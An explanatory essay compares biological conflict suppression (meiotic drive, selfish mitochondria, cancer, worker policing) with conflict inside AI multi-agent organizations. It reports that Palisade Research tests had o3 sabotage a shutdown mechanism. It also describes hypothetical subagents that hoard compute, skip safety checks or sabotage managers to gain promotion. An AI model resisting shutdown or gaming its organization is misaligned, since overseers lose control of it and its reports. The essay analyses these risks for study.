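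Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested this argument with a model. Suppose a gene changes some trait of its carrier and thereby gets into a proportion (1 + *t*)/2 of the carrier's offspring, where *t* is 0 for fair transmission and 1 if every offspring inherits the gene. The change costs the carrier a fraction *c*(trait) of its offspring. While the gene is rare, almost every carrier has a single copy, so the number of copies is multiplied each generation by

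(1 − *c*(trait)) × (1 + *t*)

The gene spreads if this multiplier is more than 1, or equivalently if *t*(1 − *c*(trait)) > *c*(trait). For example, a gene that gets into 70% of offspring (*t* = 0.4) and reduces its carrier's number of offspring by 20% has a multiplier of 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12, so it increases by 12% per generation despite this loss.

Suppression has a cost too, *c*(sup), for instance because silencing one gene takes energy or sometimes silences the wrong one. Scott and West show that a suppressor spreads from rarity when

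*c*(sup) < *c*(trait)

A suppressor of the gene in the example will spread even if it reduces its carriers' offspring by 5%. A distorter that reduced its carriers' offspring by only 3% would not be suppressed, but it would also do little damage. So the loss of offspring from suppression limits how much harm a distorter can go on doing.

Distorters also tend to evolve to become stronger, which makes suppression more likely. Variants that distort the trait more get into more offspring, so they keep replacing weaker ones until the extra transmission no longer makes up for the offspring lost. When Scott and West let distorters and suppressors arise throughout the genome, the majority of genes generally prevailed, regardless of genome size or mutation rate.

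Scott and West point out that this model does not cover *Segregation Distorter*. The distorter gains by killing rival sperm, not by changing a trait of the fly, and any harm to the fly as a whole also harms the distorter. The fly experiments therefore do not test the model directly, although they do show that suppressors can be common and that their benefits can make up for their drawbacks. The majority of genes also does not always win. *Ancient gene drives* describes driving genes that have persisted at stable frequencies, without taking over, for what may be hundreds of thousands of years.

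Fair meiosis restrains every chromosome at once, whereas a suppressor gene acts against a particular distorter. *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation* (Frank, 2003) also traces this idea to Leigh. If each chromosome has the same chance of entering a sperm or egg, a gene can increase its number of copies only by increasing the number of the animal's offspring. In the two-level Price equation, fair meiosis sets the within-group term to zero, as dividing the copies equally within each team did for the agents sharing computing time.

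### Mitochondria that out-copy their neighbours

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that use oxygen to release energy from food. They descend from free-living bacteria and still have their own small genome. Each cell contains many copies of that genome, so the copies can differ and compete with each other. A defective version that makes more copies of itself than the working version will spread within the cell, leaving the cell with less energy.

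In *Friend turned foe*, Sequeira, O’Keefe and colleagues (2024) measured selection at both levels on a mitochondrial deletion that arose by chance in a laboratory line of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The deletion removed parts of two protein-coding genes. Worms with it grew more slowly, died sooner and had about 112 offspring each, compared with 308 for normal worms.

To see what happens inside worms, the team had to prevent competition between worms. They started 15 lines from the offspring of one worm in which 34% of the mitochondrial DNA had the deletion, and let a single worm found each new generation of each line. The average share of defective DNA rose from 34% to 56% by the fifth generation and 77% by the tenth. Chance alone would have made the lines differ more from one another without raising the average share.

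In a second experiment, carriers of the deletion competed with normal worms in six populations, each starting with 50 of both. After seven generations, the team found no carriers in four populations and only a few in the other two. They estimated that carriers were 41% less fit. At that rate, carriers would fall from half of a population to about 2% in seven generations, so the team could have missed a few by testing only 30 worms per generation. In populations made up only of carriers, every worm tested still had the deletion after 60 generations. The deletion therefore declined in the mixed populations because carriers left fewer offspring, not because their descendants lost it.

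The deletion spread within worms, but competition between worms reduced it, so the outcome depended on how much the worms competed. Population size matters for the same reason. In *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies in Small, but not Large, Experimental Populations*, Phillips, Coleman-Hulbert and colleagues (2015) kept a related worm at population sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for up to 50 generations. The selfish DNA spread in small populations but not in large ones. Defective mitochondria have followed the same pattern in laboratory yeast. Natural selection removes the worst-affected hosts more reliably in a large population, while chance has more influence on which hosts reproduce in a small one.

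Cells may also help defective mitochondrial DNA spread. Worms with the deletion had about a third more mitochondrial DNA than normal worms. Biologists usually interpret such an increase as compensation for a poor energy supply, but Sequeira and colleagues note that it may also give the defective DNA more chances to multiply.

### Inheritance from one parent

In most species, offspring get their mitochondria from only one parent, usually the mother, so mitochondria from two lineages do not meet and compete in the same fertilised egg. Baker's yeast is an exception, because both parents contribute mitochondria. According to *A positive role for yeast extrachromosomal rDNA circles?*, about 1% of yeast cells lose the ability to respire and form small colonies called petites. When some petites mate with normal cells, all the offspring can inherit the defective mitochondria.

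Jasmin and Zeyl (2014), in *Rapid Evolution of Cheating Mitochondrial Genomes in Small Yeast Populations*, tested whether mating between different lineages gives cheating mitochondria an opportunity to evolve. Cheats were rare among the defective mitochondria that arose spontaneously. They still evolved when the experimenters forced the yeast to outcross, even though repeated drops to very small population sizes limited both the supply of mutations and the power of selection. Yeast that mate mostly with relatives rarely bring together different mitochondria, which may be why yeast can tolerate inheriting mitochondria from both parents.

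These results show that inheritance from one parent would remove an opportunity for conflict, but not that it evolved for that reason. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* proposes instead that it evolved because a mixture of mitochondria harms the cell, even if neither type makes more copies of itself than the other. It also argues that in models of earlier hypotheses, inheritance from one parent does not replace inheritance from both under realistic assumptions.

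Inheritance from one parent also gives no protection against defects that arise within the mother's own line, as the worm deletion did. Two other processes help with some of these. Cells break down faulty mitochondria, and each egg receives only a small sample of the mother's mitochondrial DNA, which increases the differences between offspring that selection can act on. The single-worm generations in the experiment were a different kind of bottleneck. With only one worm in each generation, selection could not favor some worms over others.

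### Cancer as selection among body cells

A mutation that makes body cells divide faster can spread among them even though it harms the animal. The mutation may let a cell ignore the signals that normally control division, and some of the cell's descendants may pick up further mutations that let them survive longer or invade other tissue. On this view, a tumour evolves by natural selection inside the body. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* (Bertolaso and Dieli, 2017) describes and partly criticises this view.

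The body's first protection is that it grows from a single cell, which biologists call a single-cell bottleneck. Suppose one in ten of the cells that could found new bodies carries a mutation for dividing too fast. If each body grows from one cell, nine in ten bodies start with no mutant cells and one in ten starts with only mutant cells. No body contains both types, so mutants have no normal neighbours to outgrow, and selection among bodies can remove the mutation. If each body instead grew from ten cells picked at random, about 65% of bodies would start with at least one mutant, and nearly all of those would also contain normal cells. With *n* randomly picked founding cells, a fraction 1/*n* of the variance lies between bodies and the rest lies within them.

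A bottleneck cannot prevent mutations that arise as the body grows, and large bodies need many cell divisions. Other mechanisms act on the mutant cells. Tumour-suppressor genes stop a damaged cell from dividing or cause it to kill itself (apoptosis). Bertolaso and Dieli distinguish controls inside the cell from signals that confine a cell to the surroundings that support it. Together, these controls are so effective that people on average develop cancer less than once in a lifetime. A human body has trillions of cells, so fewer than one cell in a trillion founds a cancer.

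If every cell in every species were equally likely to become cancerous, large, long-lived animals would have far more cancer than small, short-lived ones. According to Bertolaso and Dieli, large, long-lived species seem to have additional genetic mechanisms for suppressing cancer. Elephants, for instance, have extra copies of *TP53*, a gene that helps trigger cell suicide. This fits the idea that selection strengthens suppression in species where cancer would otherwise do more harm, though species differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

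Many animals also set aside, early in development, the cells that will become eggs and sperm. A mutation in a liver cell then can't pass to the next generation, however fast the cell divides. Ågren and colleagues report that Howe and others compared 138 species to see which of these arrangements goes with greater complexity. Early separation of the germ cells went with more types of cell, mainly because of the pattern among animals. A single-cell bottleneck showed no such association. The comparison measured complexity, not conflict, so the bottleneck may still be important for keeping cells cooperative in simple and complex bodies alike.

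### Objections to the selection account of cancer

Selection among cells does not fully explain cancer. Bertolaso and Dieli point out that researchers have struggled to show that early precancerous features spread because they give cells an advantage. The signalling pathways that make a cell divide often have a built-in brake, so a single mutation that speeds up growth may trigger the brake and give the cell no net advantage. They also describe a theory in which cancer is a stable pattern of gene activity that was already possible in the cell, perhaps left over from embryonic development. A cell might switch into that pattern, and even back out of it, without a long series of mutations. Cancer cells may also spread to other organs by using a programme that embryonic cells follow when they migrate.

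Others attribute cancer partly to the tissue, which can allow or prevent the growth of a mutant cell. These accounts do not rule out selection. Bertolaso and Dieli acknowledge evidence that cancer-related mutations spread by selection in normal tissue, and suggest that selection may matter more once a tumour has formed. A tumour therefore shows that cooperation among cells has failed, but does not on its own show that selection among the cells caused the failure.

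### Cancers that leave the body

The transmissible dog tumour spreads during mating, and the transmissible tumours of Tasmanian devils spread when the animals bite each other.

Such tumours get around both the single-cell start and the separation of the germ cells. The new host began as one cell, but tumour cells from another animal can enter it later and leave descendants without passing through an egg or sperm. The immune system normally rejects cells from another individual, which is probably one reason few such cancers exist. The known cases show that a mechanism that prevents differences among a group's members when it forms may not keep out newcomers later.

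### Workers that lay eggs

A honeybee worker can gain by laying eggs because she is more closely related to a son than to a brother. The colony loses some of her labour, because workers with active ovaries tend to do less other work. Relatedness also helps explain why other workers eat most worker-laid eggs.

A worker shares half as much with a sister's son as with the sister. A full sister's son is therefore related to her by 3/8 and a half-sister's son by 1/8. If the queen has mated with *k* males who father equal numbers of workers, another worker is a full sister with probability 1/*k*. The average relatedness of a worker to other workers' sons is then

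(1/*k*) × 3/8 + (1 − 1/*k*) × 1/8 = 1/8 + 1/(4*k*)

If the queen mated with one male, a worker's average relatedness to her sisters' sons is 3/8, compared with 1/4 to her brothers, so her genes spread more if the colony raises her sisters' sons than if it raises the queen's. With two fathers, both figures are 1/4. A honeybee queen usually mates with more than ten males, and with ten fathers a worker's average relatedness to her sisters' sons is 0.15. Her genes then spread best if she lays eggs herself and removes those of other workers.

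In 1989, Ratnieks and Visscher reported that honeybee workers remove other workers' eggs much faster than they remove the queen's. About 99% of workers' eggs disappear while the queen is alive, as noted earlier, so a worker would have to lay around a hundred to get one son. Policing thus takes away nearly all of the gain from laying, while the colony still loses the labour of workers that lay, so selection should also make workers less likely to lay. When Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared species in 2006, they found that fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective. Other differences between the species could explain this pattern, but it supports the view that policing deters workers from laying as well as removing the eggs they lay.

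Workers can also have reasons other than relatedness to police each other. If egg-laying by workers reduces the colony's output enough, other workers can gain by stopping it even when the queen has mated only once. Bourke has argued that policing, by keeping a colony stable, also made it easier for some species to evolve large differences in body size between queens and workers, and among workers with different jobs.

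### Frank's model of policing

Removing another worker's egg takes time and every colony member benefits, so it is not obvious why a worker should do this policing rather than leave it to others. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, addressed this question for groups in general, including the earliest cells, in which parasitic molecules could have multiplied without contributing anything. His theory extended work by Ratnieks and Visscher, among others.

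The argument starts with a group that has no policing. Let *z* be the effort an individual puts into competing with other group members, between 0 and 1, and let *Z* be the group's average. Competition brings an individual a larger share of what the group produces but reduces the total. A simple formula for its success is

*w* = (*z*/*Z*) × (1 − *Z*)

where *z*/*Z* is its share relative to the average and 1 − *Z* is the group's output. Now consider a gene that raises *z* by a small amount *d*. Other group members may carry the gene too, so the group's average rises by *rd*, where *r* is an individual's relatedness to its whole group, itself included. Its own extra effort increases its share by a fraction *d*/*z*. The rise in the average reduces its share by *rd*/*z* and the group's output by *rd*/(1 − *z*). Gains and losses balance when

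(1 − *r*)/*z* = *r*/(1 − *z*)

which gives *z* = 1 − *r*. Clones do not compete at all. In a group with *r* = 1/4, competition rises to 0.75 and the group produces only a quarter of what it could.

Policing adds a second trait. Let *a* be the effort an individual puts into policing, *A* the group's average, and *c* the cost to an individual of full effort. Policing divides a proportion *A* of the output equally and prevents the same proportion of the harm from competition. Success becomes

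*w* = [*A* − *ca* + (1 − *A*)(*z*/*Z*)] × [1 − (1 − *A*)*Z*]

Suppose no one polices yet and competition has settled at 1 − *r*. A gene that raises policing by *d* costs its carrier a fraction *cd* of its success. It also raises the group's average policing by *rd*, which increases output by *rdZ*. Since output was 1 − *Z* = *r*, that is a fractional increase of *dZ*, or *d*(1 − *r*). Policing therefore spreads when

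*c* < 1 − *r*

Relatives have less to gain from policing because they compete less even without it. Frank (1996) called it surprising that policing spreads so readily when relatedness is low. The formula still requires some relatedness, because if *r* were zero, a policing gene would benefit its carriers no more than anyone else.

The table shows the outcome when full policing reduces an individual's success by a fifth (*c* = 0.2). Output is a proportion of what a group could produce without competition or policing, and the last column shows output after subtracting the loss from policing.

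| Relatedness to the group | Output without policing | Does policing spread? | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes, to 0.45 of full effort | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes, to full effort | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes, to full effort | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | No | 0.90 |

Policing makes the first three groups much more productive, but it does not make their members less competitive. As policing spreads, competing does less harm to the group, and selection pushes members' competitiveness, *z*, up to its maximum of 1. The group stays productive only because policing stops most of that competition from having an effect.

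The model assumes that policing is equally effective against everyone and that a single number can represent its cost. It gives the point at which evolution stops, but not how long it takes to get there. Policing in honeybees depends on how closely workers are related to their brothers and nephews, which the model does not represent. The model does explain how a costly act that benefits the whole group can spread among individuals who are not close relatives.

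### What each mechanism removes

The table sorts these mechanisms by whether they remove differences, opportunity or gain, which is partly a matter of judgement. Cell suicide, for example, stops a mutant cell from leaving more descendants, but it also makes the remaining cells more alike.

| What the mechanism removes | Mechanism | Parts it restrains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences | Growth of a body from one cell | Body cells | New mutations arise as the body grows, and foreign tumour cells can enter |
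| Differences | Inheritance of mitochondria from one parent | Mitochondria | New defects arise within the mother's line |
| Opportunity | Fair meiosis | Chromosomes | A distorter can kill rival sperm |
| Opportunity | Suppressor genes | Driving chromosomes | Weak distorters may cost less than their suppression would |
| Opportunity | Limits on cell division | Body cells | Mutations can disable the limits |
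| Gain | Cell suicide | Body cells | Mutations can disable this too |
| Gain | Early separation of germ cells | Body cells | A tumour can still grow within one lifetime or pass to another host |
| Gain | Removal of workers' eggs | Workers | Workers can lay successfully if policing stops |

The table omits selection between collectives because it can keep a selfish part rare without removing anything inside the group. The defective worm mitochondria, for example, kept their advantage within each worm and became rare only where worms carrying them had to compete with worms without them.

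### When conflict returns

A major transition need not be permanent. In *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality*, Patten proposes that internal conflict can sometimes dissolve a collective, which Patten calls a major reversion. In this account, a collective counts as an individual to the extent that its parts' fitness interests align. Patten measures individuality in two ways. Fitness unity reflects how much harm internal conflict could do, and trait unity reflects how much the best strategy differs from part to part.

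The two measures can presumably give different results. If a queen and her workers differed widely over some trait that hardly affected the colony's output, trait unity would be low but fitness unity would be high. Where conflict is more damaging, Patten suggests that the result may be a compromise among competing parts and no longer an individual. Biologists have given this possibility little theoretical attention, and the proposal is a framework for finding and studying such reversions. Transmissible cancers are not reversions in this sense, because the tumour cells became independent while the dogs and Tasmanian devils they infect remained individuals.

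Frank's model suggests one way a reversion could begin. In the group with a relatedness of 0.5, policing has spread fully and competitive effort has risen to 1. If policing suddenly failed, output would fall from 0.80 to zero, whereas a group that had never evolved policing would have an output of 0.50. Selection would eventually bring competitive effort back down to 0.5, but only if the group survived long enough.

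## Choosing which biological transition an AI organization resembles

The cells of a body descend from one fertilised egg, whereas the nucleus and mitochondria inside each cell descend from different microbes. Biologists expect much less conflict in the first kind of union than in the second. Applying lessons from biology to an AI organization therefore requires asking which kind of union the organization resembles, if either.

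### Relatives and unrelated partners

The terms "fraternal" and "egalitarian" come from the biologist David Queller, whose lecture slides *Liberté, egalité, fraternité* compare the two kinds of transition. The members of a fraternal group are alike and interchangeable, and they first gain from being together through economies of scale. Egalitarian partners are different and cannot replace each other. They gain from the start by doing different jobs, as the ancestor of mitochondria did when it supplied its host with energy.

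The two kinds also differ in who reproduces. A sterile worker bee still passes on her genes because the queen carries many of the same ones, but if a nucleus gave up reproducing to help its mitochondria, its genes would disappear. Both egalitarian partners must therefore keep reproducing, and their interests align only if they reproduce together. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes the change this requires, in which symbionts that used to move between hosts start to pass from a host to its offspring, so that one line of inheritance replaces two.

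Hamilton's rule shows why conflict should depend on relatedness. Between unrelated partners, *r* is about zero, so selection favors helping a partner only to the extent that it also benefits the helper's own genes. Queller lists kinship as the control on conflict in fraternal groups and mutual dependence in egalitarian ones. Clones should therefore start with no conflict, families with some, and unrelated partners with the most.

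One collective can contain both egalitarian and fraternal relationships. Queller counts a cell's nucleus and mitochondria as egalitarian partners, but mitochondria of a single type within the cell as a fraternal group. So each comparison with a biological transition applies to particular parts of an AI organization, and one organization may need more than one comparison.

### Boomsma's case for a start without conflict

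In a portrait by the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, a research institute, Boomsma says that complex organisms began with no internal conflict, rather than having to reduce it.

In Bourke's summary of the theory, transitions started only in closed groups, where one founding pair supplied all the genes and none came in later. Boomsma holds that open groups, whose members could mate with outsiders and stay, never gave rise to organisms or their colonial equivalent. The founding pair's lifelong commitment made siblings worth as much as offspring, so a helper lost nothing by helping as long as *b* was greater than *c*. If that held for many generations, whole cohorts of helpers became permanently committed to helping. In insects, larvae developed into workers that could not mate.

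*Multicellularity in animals* reports that colonies with several queens, or with queens that mate several times, arose only after the transition, which took place under strict lifetime monogamy. By then a worker could not leave and found her own colony, so the colony could tolerate lower relatedness. Honeybee queens take many mates, so honeybees are a poor guide to how insect colonies began.

Bourke accepts the argument for bodies. A body's cells are genetically identical (they have a relatedness of 1), so the same genes are passed on whichever cell founds the next body. The first bodies were also small, so few mutations arose to make their cells genetically different.

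Queller adds a reason to expect little cheating even after mutations appear, if each body starts from one cell. A mutation that moves a body cell into the germ line gains an advantage from the move once, but it harms every later body that inherits it. In his model, such mutations spread only if the mutation rate is high and the cells express them late in development. Mutations that make cells divide faster are more dangerous because they gain an advantage at every division.

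The earliest animals may have had more conflict than this suggests. *Multicellularity in animals* points out that many kinds of animal can reproduce by splitting, and that the first animals may have had this ability too. When an animal splits, many cells pass into the new body together, and these can include a mutant lineage. The paper also suggests that the first animals had few cells and went through a single-cell stage fairly regularly, which would have limited the problem.

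### Why Bourke disagrees about colonies

Members of a family differ genetically, even if the parents mate for life. Bourke examines three choices that a young female faced in the families from which insect colonies evolved.

A daughter could stay and help raise her siblings or leave and breed. She was related by 1/2 on average to both her siblings and her own offspring, so Boomsma is right that there was no conflict in this case.

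A female bee larva can develop into a worker or a queen. If a colony does best with a certain number of queens, a larva that becomes a worker lets a sister be a queen in her place. She then gets nieces and nephews, related to her by 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, instead of offspring related to her by 1/2, so her genes do better if she becomes the queen. Her mother is equally related to all her daughters, so the mother's genes do equally well whichever daughter becomes a queen. Adult honeybees control which larvae become queens by how they feed them. *Melipona* bees feed all larvae equally, so the adults don't have this control. According to Queller's slides, 15.8% of *Melipona beecheii* females develop into queens, and workers behead nearly all of them within a day.

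Bourke gives most weight to the third choice, whether a worker keeps the ability to mate and replace the queen. Suppose the old queen would have 100 more offspring, half sons and half daughters, and a worker who replaced her would mate with one unrelated male. The takeover helps spread a party's genes only if the number of the new queen's offspring, multiplied by that party's relatedness to them, exceeds the same product for the old queen's remaining offspring. The other workers' relatedness is 3/8 to the new queen's offspring and 1/2 to the old queen's, so the new queen would need *n* offspring, where *n* × 3/8 > 100 × 1/2, or more than 133.

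| Party | Relatedness to the old breeder's offspring | Relatedness to the new breeder's offspring | Takeover pays if the new breeder has more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker who takes over | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100 offspring |
| Other workers | 1/2 | 3/8 | 133 offspring |
| Old queen | 1/2 | 1/4 | 200 offspring |
| Any cell in a clonal body | 1 | 1 | 100 offspring |

If the new queen would have 120 offspring, the worker gains by taking over, while the old queen and the other workers lose. The last row shows the equivalent case in a body, where a different cell lineage becomes the germ line. All the cells have the same threshold, so no conflict arises between them.

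In the small groups where colonies began, a worker had a real chance of replacing the queen, because the queen of a small colony does not outlive her workers by much and each worker has few rivals. Bourke therefore expects selection to have kept workers able to mate until takeovers stopped being worthwhile. *The diversity of social complexity in termites* describes living termites whose fertile workers can still take over a nest if a parent dies.

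Boomsma's theory rules out this conflict, because a worker who mated with an outsider would open the group. Bourke replies that nobody has firmly established that the ancestral groups were closed. In many solitary bees and wasps, females mate with outsiders while attached to a nest. Workers in bumblebees and in the wasp group that includes hornets still have the organ for storing sperm, and few ants have workers with no ovaries. That looks more like a gradual loss of reproductive ability than a single step by whole cohorts. The groups may have closed because of the transition, since outside genes stopped coming in once workers could no longer mate. Evidence that the founding queens mated only once does not settle whether the groups were closed beforehand, because such a queen could still lose her place to a daughter.

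Bourke also doubts that *b* would have stayed above *c* for so many generations on its own, because the costs and benefits of helping change with the environment. Suppressing conflict could have kept it there. A colony that wasted less on conflict would produce more and grow larger, and each worker in a larger colony would have less chance of taking over. Suppression would then have helped complete the transition even if it didn't help start it.

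### How far suppression explains the transitions

The claim that transitions happened through suppression of conflict is too broad. It is probably wrong about the origin of bodies, apart from the earlier suppression of conflict inside genomes. Whether it holds for insect colonies depends on whether the first groups were open. It is most plausible for unrelated partners, whose interests kinship cannot align. Boomsma extends his account even to unrelated partners, and dates the complex cell from when the mitochondrion's ancestor was fully enclosed in its host and reproduced only with it.

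Bodies and colonies are large groups of relatives in which many members do the same work, so losing one makes little difference and its help adds little. *Collective action in the fraternal transitions* argues that this redundancy is a puzzle for explanations based on kinship, and proposes coercion as the key to solving it. Bourke adds that we should not expect to find lineages today in which conflict was severe enough to cause extinction. The survivors' peacefulness may therefore make conflict look less important than it was.

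If the agents in an AI organization are under selection, how much policing the operator needs depends partly on whether Boomsma or Bourke is right. On Boomsma's view, starting all the agents from one source could prevent most evolutionary conflict. Bourke's view implies that this may not be enough when one of the agents can take over as the source for the rest.

### Parts that a lineage produces from within

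Subagents fit neither of Queller's categories neatly, because another agent started them and they were never independent. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* considers a third way a transition might begin: a lineage itself produces a new component, which becomes a regular part of what parents pass on to offspring. In such an autogenic transition, the old lineage and the new component would vary, reproduce and pass on their differences as one unit.

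Most things that lineages produce do not form a new individual with them. A duplicated gene remains part of the same organism, and tools and language change how people live. Transmissible tumours became independent lineages that harm their hosts. The best precedent for such a transition comes from experiments with microbes. Mutant cells that exploited simple groups could, under suitable conditions, found new groups and so act as a kind of germ line. Rainey still classes that transition as fraternal, because the cells were relatives. "Autogenic" describes where a part came from, whether or not it is related to the rest.

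Whether a subagent fits depends on what happens to its prompt after the job. Suppose a manager writes a prompt for a subagent that checks the other agents' calculations. If the prompt disappears when the job ends, the checker was only a tool. If the operator saves the team with the checker's prompt and starts later teams from that version, they inherit the checker. If teams with a checker are then reused more than teams without one, selection would act on manager and checker together, as Rainey's definition requires. But agents in unrelated teams might also copy the prompt. If it spread that way while slowing down every team that had it, the closest comparison would be a transmissible tumour.

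So we can't tell much about whether two agents will come into conflict from the fact that one started the other. A liver cell and a tumour cell both come from within the body, but only the tumour cell is in conflict with it. Rainey writes mainly about unions of humans and AI, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) makes clear that his article does not predict that any will form.

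### Copies of one model compared with clones

In a team whose agents all run on one model, every agent has the same weights, much as nearly every cell in a body has the same genome, but this similarity may not keep the team free of conflict.

Cells share interests because each copy of a gene counts equally, whichever cell it is in. This reasoning applies only in a population whose genes differ, because relatedness measures how much more alike two parties are than random members of the population. If every agent in the population runs on the same model, two teammates are no more alike in their weights than any other two agents, and relatedness cannot be calculated for the weights.

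Relatedness can be calculated for anything that varies among agents and gets copied, such as prompts. Suppose that half the agents in a large population have a line in their prompts telling them to hold on to spare computing time, and that the operator reuses the prompts of agents with high individual scores. If all the agents in each team start from the same prompt, their relatedness for that line is 1. If the operator instead assigns prompts at random to agents in teams of ten, an agent's relatedness to its whole team is only 1/10, because the agent itself is a tenth of the team. In Frank's model without policing, competition settles at 1 − *r*, so it would be zero in the first case and 0.9 of its maximum in the second, even though the agents' weights are identical in both.

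Biologists treat cancer in the same way. Bourke attributes the difference in interests between a tumour and the body to the tumour's mutations, however similar their cells are otherwise.

If nothing is under selection, conflict depends on what the agents are trying to do, and copies of a model can have very different goals. A liver cell and a nerve cell also respond to different signals, but selection on whole bodies shaped those signals, so they usually direct each cell towards part of a common task. Nothing comparable ensures that two subagents' prompts are compatible. In the sepsis example, the two coding agents were given opposed targets. Two copies that read different memory files may also come to disagree about what the job requires. If a developer keeps training two copies with different rewards, their weights change and they stop being copies.

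In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law should tell AI agents apart by their goals. They trace an agent's goals to its training data, two further stages of training, the provider's and user's prompts, and the environment in which it works. Copies of a model share all their training but can have different prompts and environments.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. In one version, Betty does not care what happens to Anna, so punishing Anna for something Betty did will not deter Betty. In another, both twins are satisfied if either gets what she wants, so Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty carries on. The law would need to treat the twins as two agents in the first version and as one in the second. A genetic test could not distinguish the two versions, because the twins' genes are identical in both.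 Similarly, checking that two AI agents run on the same weights would not show whether to treat them as one agent or two.

Copies with the same goal can also come into conflict if the goal refers to the agent that has it. Two copies that want a user to get help can divide the work, but two that each want to be the one who helps will compete for it. Arbel and colleagues call the second kind of goal indexical. They also note that "copy" can mean the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt, or the whole conversation so far. A copy of the whole conversation is the closest to a clone, but it and the original will still diverge as each receives new messages.

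Arbel and colleagues cite a little evidence on how models treat their own copies. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers wrote in the prompt that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is a lot to infer from one change of wording, which also made the shutdown sound more final. The tests, as they describe them, did not have two copies work toward different goals, so they provide little evidence about how subagents on one model would treat each other.

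### Organizations built from several companies' models

Other organizations combine models from several developers. *How to Count AIs* opens with a home-network job involving agents based on Claude, GPT and Qwen, along with Amazon's Alexa. Such a group resembles an egalitarian union in some ways, because the models come from separate training runs and an operator may have chosen them for different strengths.

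*Individuality Through Ecology* distinguishes fraternal from egalitarian transitions by ancestry. Fraternal transitions join parts with a very recent common ancestor, while egalitarian ones join parts whose ancestors separated long ago. Two versions of one model that a company has adapted for different jobs are still relatives by this test, even if they now behave quite differently. Models that two companies trained separately are closer to unrelated partners.

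A commercial AI model depends less on any one organization than a mitochondrion does on its cell. Mitochondria can no longer live outside cells, so they leave more descendants only if their cells do. A commercial model runs for many customers at once, so the success of any one organization hardly affects how widely the model is used. In principle, this allows an evolutionary conflict. Suppose a company charges by the amount of text its model produces and keeps whichever version earns the most. If customers cannot easily tell how much text a job needs, wordier versions could spread while costing each organization more than they are worth. But if most of the model's use came through a single team template that always paired it with the same partner, the two models would gain and lose users together, more like a host cell and its mitochondria.

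Models from different companies can work well together without a goal conflict if their instructions are compatible, and switching to a single model will not resolve a conflict caused by clashing instructions.

### Matching an organization to a transition

The way an AI organization is copied shows which transition it resembles better than its org chart does. Comparing a manager and its subagents to an insect queen and her workers is useful only if later agents inherit something from the manager and a subagent can take over its role. If the operator promotes a subagent whenever a manager fails, and the new manager pastes its own prompt into every agent it starts, prompts that get subagents promoted will spread, even if they do so by making the current manager fail. If the operator instead always restarts a failed manager from a saved version, subagents cannot take over, and the organization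 is more like a body.

The table matches features of an organization to the nearest biological case. The matches are inferences from the biology, and nobody has tested them on AI organizations.

| How the organization is copied | Nearest biological case | Evolutionary conflict to expect |
|---|---|---|
| All agents start from one saved source, and only that source passes to the next team | A body that grows from one cell | Little at first, and more if agents can edit what the next team inherits |
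| Agents inherit different prompts or notes, and a subagent can become the source for later agents | An insect colony in which a worker can replace the queen | Conflict over which agent becomes the source |
| The parts spread by separate routes, such as models from different companies | A union of unrelated partners | The most, unless the parts can spread only together |
| A subagent's prompt, written during a job, becomes part of the saved team | A transition from within | Little if the prompt spreads only with the team, and more if it can spread alone |
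| Nothing that differs among the agents affects what later jobs use | None | None, though goals can still conflict |

An organization can match several rows at once. For example, if its models come from different companies but its prompts all come from one template, the third row applies to the models and the first row to the prompts.

Some organizations fit none of the biological cases even though their templates have a long line of ancestors. An operator may rewrite a template after every job, or merge the notes of two unrelated teams. The next version then depends mainly on what the operator wants, and hardly at all on which earlier version was copied most. In such an organization, reading the instructions is more useful for predicting conflict than working out how the agents are related.

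## Telling conflict between levels from other failures in AI organizations

Suppose a coding subagent leaves a safety check out of its program. The manager may never have mentioned the check. The subagent may be able to keep any computing time it saves. Or its prompt may descend from earlier ones that an operator reused because agents with those prompts skipped checks and finished early. The program looks the same in all three cases, but a forgotten instruction involves no conflict, and only the inherited prompt could involve an evolutionary conflict.

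### Three questions to ask of any incident

Three questions separate most cases of this kind:

1. Did the subagent gain something, such as reward, resources or continued running, at the organization's cost?
2. Would the behaviour stop if the subagent's gain depended on how well the whole organization did?
3. Do later agents inherit the trait behind the behaviour, and is it spreading?

When a subagent harms its organization but gains nothing by it, the problem is a coordination failure rather than a conflict, because the agents have failed to fit their work together. If the subagent does gain, and would have behaved differently had it gained only when the organization did, the two have a goal conflict. The conflict is also evolutionary if later agents inherit the trait behind the behavior and the trait spreads because of the gain.

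"Gain" must include reaching a target that someone has set. In the sepsis task, the coding agent told to cut the cost per patient gains when it discharges more patients, even though nobody pays it. The operator could make the agent's gain depend on the whole organization by replacing its target with the organization's full target.

| Does the subagent gain at the organization's cost? | Does the behaviour stop when the gain depends on the whole? | Do later agents inherit the trait, and is it spreading? | Diagnosis |
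|---|---|---|---|
| No | There is no separate gain to change | Usually not | Coordination failure |
| Yes | Yes | No | Goal conflict |
| Yes | Yes, though perhaps only over several rounds of copying | Yes, because of the gain | Evolutionary conflict |
| It seems to | No | No | The apparent gain is not the cause, so look at the instructions and training |

A fault can also spread without any conflict between levels. If an operator keeps reusing a template that omits a safety check, every new team lacks that check. But if the operator would have reused the template just as often with the check included, the omission did not cause its own spread.

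The questions need different evidence. The organization's rules usually show what each agent can gain. Finding out whether the behaviour would stop requires changing how the gain works and running the job again. Finding out whether a trait is spreading requires counts over several rounds, and the Price equation can then divide the change between the levels. The record of a single incident therefore often leaves the second and third questions open.

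### One agent compared with an organization

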